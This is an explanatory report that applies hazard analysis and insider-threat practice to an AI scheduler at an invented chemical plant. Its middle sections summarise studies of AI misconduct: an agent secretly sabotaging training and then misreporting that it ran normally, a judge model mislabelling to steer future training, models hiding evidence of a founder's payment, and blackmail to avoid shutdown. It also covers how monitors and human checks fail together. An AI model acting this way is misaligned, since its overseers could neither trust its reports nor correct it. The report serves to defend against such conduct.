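| After barriers | Remote (1 in 100,000); Serious risk |
| Acceptance | Plant director, with the written agreement of the operators' representative |
| Not established | Whether one cause could defeat both checks; how often reminders alone change a decision |
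| Log access | Administrator only; the scheduler neither edits nor drafts entries |

The source of this hazard can change in an afternoon, so an annual review would be too slow. The entry therefore also lists the events that reopen it and what staff do in the meantime.

| Event | Until the review is finished |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or retrains the model, or changes its scoring rule | Keep the old model or use the fixed calendar |
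| The scheduler is due to gain a data source, a permission or a new way to contact staff | Withhold it |
| The supplier reports that the model is near a manipulation or stealth threshold | Repeat both planted-error tests, with new kinds of error |
| An overseer misses a planted error | Add a second reader for the test sheets |
| Someone finds a real discrepancy, at this plant or at another that uses the same model | Recheck every approval that relied on the affected summaries |
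| The supervisor's weekly number of recommendations rises by a quarter | Cap the number she handles |
| Twelve months pass without any of these | Repeat the planted-error tests before renewing the acceptance |

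## Why several human checks can fail together

The invented plant's log entry gives a misleading summary a 1 in 200 chance of getting past both the supervisor and the records clerk. That figure is the product of their miss rates, 5% and 10%, and it is valid only if the clerk is no more likely to miss a misleading summary when the supervisor has missed it too. The entry lists this assumption as not established, and there is good reason to doubt it, because both read the same test sheets.

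### Slices, holes and bow-ties

James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when the holes line up. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a US government glossary entry, uses the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. In this example, the barriers include labels on the scans, a mark the surgeon makes when first meeting the patient, and another look at the records in the operating room.

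Some holes are *active failures*, meaning unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Others are *latent conditions*, such as understaffing, which come from how managers design or run the system, as RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model* explains. At the plant, the supervisor's signature is an active failure and the scoring rule that rewards approvals is a latent condition. Reason's *Human error* (2000) contrasts this system approach with a person approach, which focuses on front-line staff's mistakes.

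Human checks can fail together more often than the Swiss cheese model suggests if one cause can weaken every check, or if something is looking for their weaknesses. In the model, each check is a slice of cheese, and the holes line up only by bad luck, which is rare.

A bow-tie diagram makes shared barriers easier to see. For this hazard, the event in the middle is "The supervisor signs a postponement that the valve's full record does not justify." The left side has four causes, each with its own barrier.

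| Cause | Barrier on this path only |
|---|---|
| Training rewards the scheduler for approvals | The supplier scores summaries against the original records instead |
| The scheduler has a downtime target | The plant leaves safety tests out of the target |
| The scheduler does not read the notes field | Contractors enter every result in a fixed field |
| A contractor plants instructions in his notes | A filter removes free text before the scheduler reads the record |

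All four paths then run through the supervisor's reading of the test sheets and the clerk's count of the failures. On the right side, one path leads from the signature to a jammed valve, rising pressure and a burst vessel. Its barriers are the safety engineer's weekly sample, which may lead to the approval being reopened, and an interlock that cuts the heat when the pressure gets too high. Another path leads to bad approvals for other valves in the same summary, and its barrier is a recheck of everything that relied on that summary.

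Drawing the supervisor and the clerk on each of the four left-hand paths produces eight boxes, but those boxes represent only two people, who share one set of sheets.

### How much credit a human check gets

Process engineers expect a human check to be effective, independent and auditable, like any other barrier. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) summarise how the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) applies these criteria to people. The person must be able to do the task in the time available. The site must test the response, for example through drills, and auditors must check the results. No single failure may disable two protection layers.

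An operator's correction does not count as a separate barrier if the operator's own mistake started the trouble, because whatever caused the mistake may still be present. Bridges and colleagues mention fatigue, overwork and faulty instructions as causes, and a false belief works the same way. If the pressure rises a month after the supervisor signed, she may respond slowly to the alarm because she still thinks the relief valve will open, so her response does not count as a separate barrier either.

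A human response is usually assigned a failure probability of 0.1, which reduces the estimated risk tenfold. Bridges and colleagues accept that figure without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit criteria and instructions, can act alone, and can see whether the action worked. The supervisor has ten minutes and would see no sign that a postponement was bad, so she does not meet two of these conditions. The conditions come from a section that CCPS largely cut from its 2015 guidelines before publication, so they reflect the consultants' practice more than an official rule.

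Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also draws a line at a tenfold reduction in risk. In its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that needs an operator's response counts as low-integrity if the plant claims no more than that reduction. If the plant claims more, the alarm and the operator together count as a safety instrumented system and must meet a more demanding standard. HSE does not say how reliable an operator is.

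Giving an approval is a different task from answering an alarm, but the comparison suggests that the plant's log overstates the supervisor's reliability. By the log's figures, the supervisor misses fewer than one error in 20. If each person had a 0.1 chance of missing an error, one attempt in 100 would succeed, and even that assumes that the two checks are independent. In a presentation on human factors, HSE's laboratory (HSL, 2016) calls it "problematic" to demonstrate that an operator is independent of the other layers.

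### Barriers that do not depend on belief

A misleading summary can immediately defeat a barrier only if the barrier relies on someone's judgement, which physical limits do not. Bridges and colleagues reproduce a worksheet for storage spheres that can withstand 1.95 megapascals and are fed by a column that can produce at most 1.75. Misleading someone would not change either limit, although according to the worksheet, the pressure could still get too high if the spheres were completely full and the liquid warmed and expanded.

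| Barrier at the plant | Relies on judgement when it acts? | How a false belief could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel stronger than any pressure its feed can produce | No | Someone approves a more powerful pump |
| Interlock that cuts the heat at a set pressure, using its own sensor | No | Someone postpones its test or approves a bypass |
| Lock that prevents start-up once the valve's test is two years old | No | Someone approves an override |
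| Alarm that an operator must answer | Yes | The operator expects the relief valve to cope |
| Supervisor's reading of the test sheets | Yes | She reads them after deciding that the delay is reasonable |
| Clerk's count of the failures | Partly | He accepts an incomplete set of sheets |

People also maintain the automatic barriers, so an adviser that misleads those people can undermine the barriers too, though more slowly. HSE notes elsewhere that alarms, trips and interlocks may be independent or may share elements such as the human interface and management systems. At the plant, the interlock and the valve share the scheduler, which plans the tests for both.

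Suppose the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years and the interlock fails one time in 100. The relief valve is then needed once in 1,000 years, which is the rate used in the log. If slanted summaries also lead the supervisor to postpone the interlock's tests until it fails one time in 20, the valve is needed once in 200 years. Leaving aside the two human checks, the chance of a burst over the reactor's life rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 100, although the log entry for the valve looks the same. The plant could prevent this by testing interlocks on a fixed calendar that the scheduler cannot change.

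### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

If each of *n* independent checks misses an error with probability *p*, they all miss it with probability *pⁿ*. Three such checks that each miss one error in ten would together miss one in 1,000, so adding another signature seems like an easy way to improve safety.

The *beta-factor model* is a simple correction for common-cause failure. It assumes that a share β of each check's failures comes from a cause that defeats all the checks at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. The chance that every check fails is then about

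βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.1, β = 0.1 and *n* = 3, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09³, or 0.0107, more than ten times the 0.001 for independent checks. Almost all of it comes from the first term, which does not depend on *n*, so even ten checks would leave the result at about 0.01. Halving β would reduce it much more, to about 0.006 with three checks.

An incomplete set of test sheets is the obvious reason the supervisor and the clerk might both miss an error. A contractor might record a failure only in an email, for example. If that happens in one attempt in 50, both will miss the error however carefully they read. Adding this 2% to the log's 0.5% gives about 2.5%, so about one attempt in 40 gets through instead of one in 200. The two checks can also fail together because a deadline hurries both people, or because several controls gradually weaken under the same pressure.

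### Some messages are harder to catch than others

Checks can also fail together when no single event disables them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems that run several independently written programs and take a majority vote. In their model, the chance of failure varies with the input, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

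Let *p(x)* be the chance that a reviewer misses the misleading message *x*. If *n* similar reviewers judge that message separately, they all miss it with probability *p(x)ⁿ*. Averaging over all messages gives E[*p(x)ⁿ*], where E means the average. This is never lower than (E[*p(x)*])ⁿ, the estimate based on the average miss rate and the assumption that reviewers' misses are independent. For two or more reviewers, the two figures are equal only if every message is equally hard to catch. With two reviewers, the gap is exactly the variance of *p(x)*.

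Suppose 90% of misleading messages are easy to catch, and each reviewer misses them 5% of the time. The other 10% are hard, and each reviewer misses them 90% of the time. The chance that three reviewers all miss a message is 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.9³, or 7.3%. This is about 30 times the 0.25% obtained by cubing the average miss rate of 13.5%. Nearly all of these joint failures involve the hard messages.

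Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap in a hypothetical but plausible case where each program failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs. A designer who assumed the programs failed independently would expect five of them to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. After allowing for hard inputs, the designer would need 17 programs.

Their model assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. This is reasonable for radar signals or the weather, but not for a system that writes its own messages and earns a reward for each approval. If the scheduler always produces one of the hard messages, three reviewers all fail 73% of the time, and ten all fail 35% of the time. The scheduler doesn't need a way to identify the hard messages, because training on approvals will favour whichever ones get through.

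These figures assume that any one reviewer can stop the approval. If the plant goes by majority vote instead, adding reviewers makes the hard messages more likely to get through. A single reviewer misses such a message 90% of the time, while a majority of three misses it 97% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting makes failure more likely on any input that more than half the population gets wrong. However, giving every reviewer a veto blocks more sound recommendations. If each of three reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of them, together they will reject about 14%.

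### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the best-known test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million randomly generated cases.

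Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 shared failures. The actual number was about ten times higher, roughly 100 standard deviations from the expected result, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

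About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Using programmers from two universities did not help, because in the preliminary analysis every shared fault involved versions from both. The program by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

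Knight and Leveson tested one small problem, mostly with programmers who had less than a year of outside experience, and did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They concluded only that a system of multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

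The supervisor and her colleagues are in some ways worse off than the student programmers. The students made the same mistakes because the problem was difficult, and nothing in the experiment selected cases to exploit those mistakes. Each student also had the complete specification, whereas several overseers at the plant may receive the same incomplete summary.

### Panels of AI reviewers

A company short of human reviewers may ask several AI models to vote on a system's output. Researchers have measured how much such models' errors overlap, usually by converting a panel into an equivalent number of independent reviewers. For *n* reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.39, for example, nine reviewers are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more reviewers can't raise that number above 2.6.

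*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine AI models from seven families was worth only two independent votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent voters of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of those errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a different test with fixed answers.

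The mistakes of more accurate models are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, while ten less accurate judges, built from five small open models, were equivalent to 3.5.

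The cause is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for the small models, and on the main test the correlation between the leading models hardly changed. The leading models may therefore share blind spots that weaker models do not have. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly reports that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. It also finds that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, which is a reason not to have a model review the work of similar models.

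Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet the panel beat every member. But in Kohli's tests, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better. A company therefore has to check a panel against known answers to find out whether it is an improvement.

None of these experiments involved a system trying to deceive the judges. The correlations describe mistakes on ordinary questions. A system that learned which questions the judges tend to get wrong together could do much more damage than we would expect from the averages.

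### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update, which flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through a review process with several different checks.

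The results of automated tests of the model's behaviour were generally good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about changes in its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers had to weigh the good results against the testers' unease, and they released the update.

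These checks were less independent than they looked. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. The user trial also relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in it. Only the expert testers, who were using a different standard, noticed anything.

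In the managers' defence, "slightly off" is a vague complaint, and a company that held back every update whose tone somebody disliked would release few updates. Nothing suggests that the model misled OpenAI's reviewers about itself, so this isn't a case of deception, and the managers had the testers' comments. Their mistake was to treat the tests and the user trial as outnumbering the testers, when neither was designed to detect this fault.

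OpenAI has since promised to block releases on the basis of such judgements even when the user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial in which volunteers give feedback. The chemical plant could easily make the same mistake by judging its scheduler on how often supervisors approve its recommendations, which is what training rewards.

### What diversity would have to mean

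Reviewers who differ should share fewer blind spots, but the differences that organisations usually choose have a disappointing record. Knight and Leveson's students made overlapping errors even though they came from different universities and had studied subjects from astronomy to management science. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among models from Google alone (0.40). In *SynthAVE*, using different model families helped, but the correlation between families was still 0.34, compared with 0.53 within them. Kohli estimates that even ten human annotators are equivalent to only four to six independent ones.

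If one reviewer misses message *x* with probability *p(x)* and another misses it with probability *q(x)*, they both miss a random message with probability E[*p*]E[*q*] + Cov(*p*, *q*). The covariance is positive when both reviewers tend to miss the same messages and negative when each tends to catch the messages the other misses. A difference in age, training or manufacturer therefore reduces joint failures only if it changes which messages a reviewer finds hard.

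The supervisor in the earlier example misses 90% of the hardest tenth of messages and 5% of the rest. Two such supervisors both miss a random message 8.3% of the time, or 81% of the time if the scheduler always sends a hard one. A clerk might instead count the failures from the original sheets without seeing the summary, and get the count wrong 10% of the time whatever the summary contains. If this clerk replaces one of the supervisors, the joint miss rate falls to 1.35%, or 9% if the scheduler always sends a hard message. The clerk and supervisor together do far better than three supervisors would, although the supervisor catches only a tenth of the hard messages.

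The clerk is useful because he has different evidence and answers a narrower question. He reports how many times the valve failed rather than judging whether a delay is reasonable, and the scheduler cannot message him. A colleague who gives him the summary "for context" would remove much of that advantage. For the same reason, requiring two people to approve an action adds little if both base their decisions on the same page.

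Weak reviewers can make a panel less accurate even when their errors are largely independent, because they can outvote good reviewers. Hossain and colleagues got their largest number of effective votes, 3.8, by mixing six leading models with five small ones, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Weak reviewers are more useful when a single objection is enough to trigger a proper look at the evidence.

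Training can also make checkers less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs more alike. If the plant trains the supervisor, the clerk and the safety engineer on the same planted errors, each will catch more errors of those kinds, but all three may miss the same other kinds. It would be better to leave some kinds of error out of the training and use them only to measure how well the checkers perform.

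The plant can't settle the matter by measurement alone. The supervisor caught 60 planted errors and the clerk caught 30, but in separate exercises, so the results don't show how often both would miss the same error. To find out, the plant would have to send the same errors past both of them. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 200 gets past both would require about 600 planted errors without a single joint miss. At one a week, that takes more than 11 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions of life-critical software fail independently.

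The alternative is to look for shared causes in the design. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers work out how redundant parts could fail together and change the design, rather than relying on chance to make the parts different. For each check, the plant can list where its evidence comes from, who can contact the person doing it, who sets that person's deadlines and what training they have had. Anything that appears on two lists is a possible common cause.

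The test sheets are on both the supervisor's list and the clerk's. Until the plant changes that, it should count the two checks as a single barrier with a 5% miss rate, which puts the chance of a burst at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. That is still Remote on the defence department's scale, so correcting the figure leaves the risk rated Serious. A check that uses different evidence would help more than a third person reading the same sheets. For example, the plant could pick one in ten postponed valves at random, remove it at the next shutdown and test whether it opens.

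## What insider-threat programmes offer

Banks, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants have long had to guard against *insider threat*, the risk that someone with authorised access will use it to cause harm. CERT, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) used these cases to draw up 22 practices in the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. The cases are much better evidence about insiders who were caught than about those who were not.

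CERT's definition covers unintentional harm as well as malice, which suits an AI system whose motives nobody can establish. But it refers to an "individual", and Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that most US government rules similarly refer to "a person" or "personnel". They call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. This fairly describes the damage, but the remedies differ more than the phrase suggests, because many rely on things only people have, such as a career to lose.

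The invented chemical plant has two possible insiders. One is the scheduler, which has permission to read the test records and write the summaries. The other is the honest supervisor, once the scheduler has convinced her that every postponement she signs is safe. Cases like hers may be fairly common. A Ponemon report cited by TechTarget attributed 20% of insider events to compromised or manipulated users and 27% to malicious intent, although "compromised" could include people whose passwords were stolen.

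| Measure | With the scheduler as the insider | With the supervisor as the insider |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can read test records but not change them | She can postpone each test only once |
| Separation of duties | A separate program records what appeared on her screen | Whoever runs the shift cannot approve the delay |
| Two-person rule | A second model must agree to each recommendation | The safety engineer must also sign |
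| Vetting and continuing evaluation | Staff test each new model on old cases with known answers | The plant checks her qualifications, then plants errors in her work |
| Behavioural monitoring | A monitor flags summaries that seem slanted | The safety engineer tracks how often and how quickly she approves |
| Routes for raising concerns | It can report that its downtime target conflicts with a test | Colleagues can question an approval without going through her |

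### Limits on access

*Least privilege* means giving each person only the access their job requires. It transfers well to AI because it works whatever the insider's motive. The software security organisation OWASP extends it to "Least Agency", which also restricts what an agent may do, how often and where, according to ISACA's *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat*. Such limits are hard to enforce if several agents share a login, because nobody can tell which one acted.

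*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) shows how an AI agent can sabotage work when an organisation restricts the wrong permission. In a simulated AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent that had objected to an experiment on another model. The fictional project leader restricted where the agent could post messages, but it could still write to a folder from which the training program loaded its files. In one run, the agent put a file of zeros there. Training appeared to succeed without making the intended change, and the agent reported that training had gone normally. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked detailed questions about the files. Removing its write access to the folder would have blocked this method.

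Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Eleven other models hid their interference only once in 220 runs combined, though many of them interfered openly. These figures don't rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues looked for situations that produce failures partly by testing them on Gemini.

Least privilege limits the damage from any one of the supervisor's mistaken beliefs. If she can postpone a valve's test only once, the scheduler can gain at most one extra interval by misleading her. The rule doesn't depend on anyone suspecting her, so it is easier to apply to a respected colleague. The plant would need someone outside production to handle real emergencies, such as a contractor going out of business.

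### Two people who can be misled together

*Separation of duties* gives different steps of a task to different people, and the *two-person rule* requires two people to act together. Both rest on the idea that it is hard to corrupt two people at once.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how thieves defeated a two-person rule at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland in 2004. The vault would open only if two managers worked together, so the thieves kidnapped both managers' families and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database the guide cites. In a survey of nuclear security experts, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none thought the same of several insiders working together.

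Corrupting a second person takes a human criminal extra effort and risks exposure, because that person may refuse and call the police. The scheduler can send the same slanted page to both the supervisor and the safety engineer with no extra effort, and if both believe it, neither has anything to report. A second signature therefore protects much less against a shared false belief than against bribery, as the arithmetic of common causes also suggests.

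Splitting authority still helps when the two parties have different powers, as the scheduler and the supervisor do, or different evidence, as when the records clerk never sees the summary. The plant should also count its overseers among the people who might cause harm. In the same database, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites.

An AI model is not always dependable as the second person in a two-person check, because it may change its verdict to suit its preferences. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in every case, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When Anthropic's Mythos Preview learned that this label would train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. It did so 16.7% of the time when the "compliant" label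 would have that effect instead. A stricter definition of compliance cut the error rate to 6.7%, though mostly because the model then declined to give a usable label.

Models from other companies made far fewer of these errors, but the researchers had chosen cases that involved values Claude models tend to defend. The plant could reduce the problem by letting a checking model abstain and by not telling it how its verdict will be used.

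A model may also help a dishonest human instead of checking him. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a company founder asked an AI agent to tidy up files that showed a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered records in ways that could hide the evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

### Vetting, and the warning signs at Fort Hood

Background checks transfer badly to AI systems. Bunn and Sagan note that the checks often miss signs of trouble even in people, and that some employees become criminals only after years in the job. The supervisor would have passed any check when the plant hired her, because nothing was wrong then. The scheduler has no past outside its training and tests, and its supplier can replace it overnight.

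*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". This is true by definition, because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves well in tests and badly in use. The argument doesn't show how common such agents are, but it is a reason to keep checking a system after it has passed its tests.

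Continuing evaluation works only if somebody acts on what it finds. In November 2009, Major Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people and wounded 29 at Fort Hood in Texas. For years, he had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and superiors. Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by Amy Zegart, give several reasons why nobody stopped him. Removing an officer was slow, and the army wanted to keep his psychiatric skills. Some officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. Others knew he would soon move to another base and no longer be their responsibility.

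The army kept detailed notes on each officer only at his current base and destroyed them when he moved. The evaluation reports that went with Hasan to each new base were all positive, and some praised his interest in extremism as research. An FBI-led task force in San Diego had found emails between Hasan and a foreign terrorist and wanted an investigation, but the Washington office was responsible for the case. Its reviewer read only the positive reports and decided the emails were part of a research project. Nobody interviewed Hasan or his colleagues. Each office thought the other was monitoring his later emails.

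Much like the supervisor at the plant, the Washington reviewer relied on summaries by people who had reasons to leave out bad news, while the more detailed files stayed elsewhere. The innocent explanation was also plausible, since a psychiatrist might well study extremism. Similarly, if the supervisor began approving every recommendation within a minute, her colleagues could just as easily decide that she had become more experienced or that the scheduler had improved. To find out, someone would have to compare a few of her approvals with the test sheets.

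The people being evaluated must not know when a test is coming. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, a security contractor received $2.2 million in bonuses and "outstanding" scores for repelling mock attacks. Its managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. The supervisor's record of catching 60 planted errors would mean very little if someone had warned her to expect them.

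### Testing models as insiders

In 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments that placed AI models inside fictional companies. Some models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down or replaced, which this report classes as putting pressure on an overseer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so on the same evaluation.

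In a technical post with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain why part of that improvement is less reassuring than it looks. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations similar to those in the tests. Its average rate of misconduct across blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%.

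A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised *users* facing ethical dilemmas, worked just as well, and that model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. Training directly on situations like those in the evaluation can lower the measured rate without making the model much safer elsewhere. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 this way, so their good scores are weak evidence, as a perfect interview would be if the candidate had seen the questions. Later Claude models did not receive this training, so their scores are stronger evidence.

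Low scores can also occur because a model doesn't find the harmful option. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 94 conflicts in which it could protect its goal only by doing harm. The model took the harmful option in 45.3% of runs when its instructions spelled the option out, in 25.4% when it had to work out the option from messages already open, and in 2.8% when it also had to find the messages.

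That last figure is weak evidence of good behaviour, because in 84% of those runs the model neither caused the harm nor refused. In the remaining runs, it chose the harm about one time in six. A more capable model might reach that choice far more often. With all the facts in a single prompt, the model also chose harm more often when it had to issue a command (73.8%) than when it described its next action in a sentence (47.8%). Asking a system what it would do may therefore underestimate how often it would cause harm.

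The usual objection to these experiments is that researchers script the scenario, include a temptation to misbehave and often leave the model few good alternatives. Some models also notice that the setting is contrived. In 12 of its 20 runs in the simulated laboratory, Gemini said that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and four of the other eight, but these numbers are too small to show whether its suspicion made a difference. Pistillo and colleagues, who want governments to treat models as insider risks, accept that misconduct in a contrived setting doesn't mean a model will behave the same way in real use. The experiments can show which controls an agent can get around, but they can't provide the likelihoods needed for a hazard log.

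### What a 2% false-alarm rate does to the staff

When the behaviour being monitored is rare, even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one interaction in 1,000 is manipulative, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of honest interactions. In 100,000 interactions, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and flags 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, are real.

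At the plant, this would be tolerable. With ten recommendations a week, the safety engineer would get about ten false alarms a year and a real one roughly every two years. She would have time to investigate each one, though she may have dismissed 20 in a row by the time a real one arrives. At an AI company with a million interactions a day, the same monitor would raise nearly 21,000 alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 435 people working eight-hour shifts.

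Someone who closes every alarm as false would be right 96% of the time, so staff learn to dismiss alarms. They also learn to accept the system's explanations, because most of those they read are true. If tired staff dismiss half of the real alarms, the overall catch rate falls from 90% to 45%, while the monitor's test results stay the same.

In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant and set off several detectors. Nobody checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering but assumed it was construction work.

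The monitor in the example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, instead of 2%, for half of its alarms to be real. A second automatic test could help. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and only 2% of the false ones, about two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real, provided the two tests did not make the same mistakes. The plant could also monitor most closely the decisions where manipulation is more likely, such as postponements for valves that failed recently. If one in 20 of those postponements were manipulative, about 70% of the original monitor's alarms on them would be real.

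The same arithmetic applies to warning signs in people. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or colleague. That figure doesn't measure how many worrying employees never sabotage anything, so it is a weaker case for watching staff closely than it seems. Gardner and colleagues recommend establishing a baseline of normal behaviour, but this could fail for the supervisor. If the scheduler had already won her over when the plant measured her baseline, constant approval would count as normal.

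An insider should also be unable to see what the people monitoring them are doing. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to check whether he was under investigation. Likewise, the scheduler should not be able to read the monitor's alarms or the notes of the people who check them.

### Deterrence and routes for raising concerns

Deterrence works on people who know they are doing wrong and fear getting caught. The official report on Hanssen listed his conviction that he could "get away with it" among the causes of his spying. The supervisor does not fear getting caught, because she thinks her approvals are correct. Penalties in training can change what the scheduler does, but they may teach it to avoid detection instead of being honest. The usual advice to look for unhappy employees also does not help much with a supervisor who is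 getting on well with her adviser.

Routes for raising concerns are more promising, but requiring staff to report suspicious behaviour is not enough. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and voiced militant views to fellow union members. The rules required them to report this, but apparently none did. Few people would want to report that a colleague has fallen under a computer's influence. The plant could make concerns easier to raise by letting anyone ask for a second look at a particular approval without saying anything about the person who signed it.

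An AI system could also have a route for raising objections. A better hearing for Gemini's objections in the simulated laboratory would have given the agent a permitted alternative, though it might not have changed the outcome. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) examines the related question of whether such routes can lead a model to report a flaw in its task instead of exploiting it.

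At the plant, the scheduler could tell the safety engineer that it cannot meet its downtime target without delaying a valve test. But a free-text message would also give it a new way to persuade her, so it should use a fixed form with the valve's number, the test date and the conflicting target. She should check all three against the plant's own records.

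## What defence against social engineering offers

Social engineering means getting people to grant access or approval by deceiving or pressuring them. The best-studied kind is *phishing*, in which an attacker sends an email that looks legitimate so that the recipient will click a link, type in a password or open a harmful file. Victims are usually honest and have the authority to do what they did, like the supervisor at the invented chemical plant. Companies teach staff to recognise such tricks and set up procedures that limit the damage when someone is fooled. Large trials have found that the teaching does very little, so the procedures are a more useful model for the plant.

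### Teaching people to spot a trick

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. The review *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) shows that early studies of anti-phishing training, many of them small, had mixed results. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample, the 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. Each employee received about one simulated email a month for eight months. The hospital randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message after clicking.

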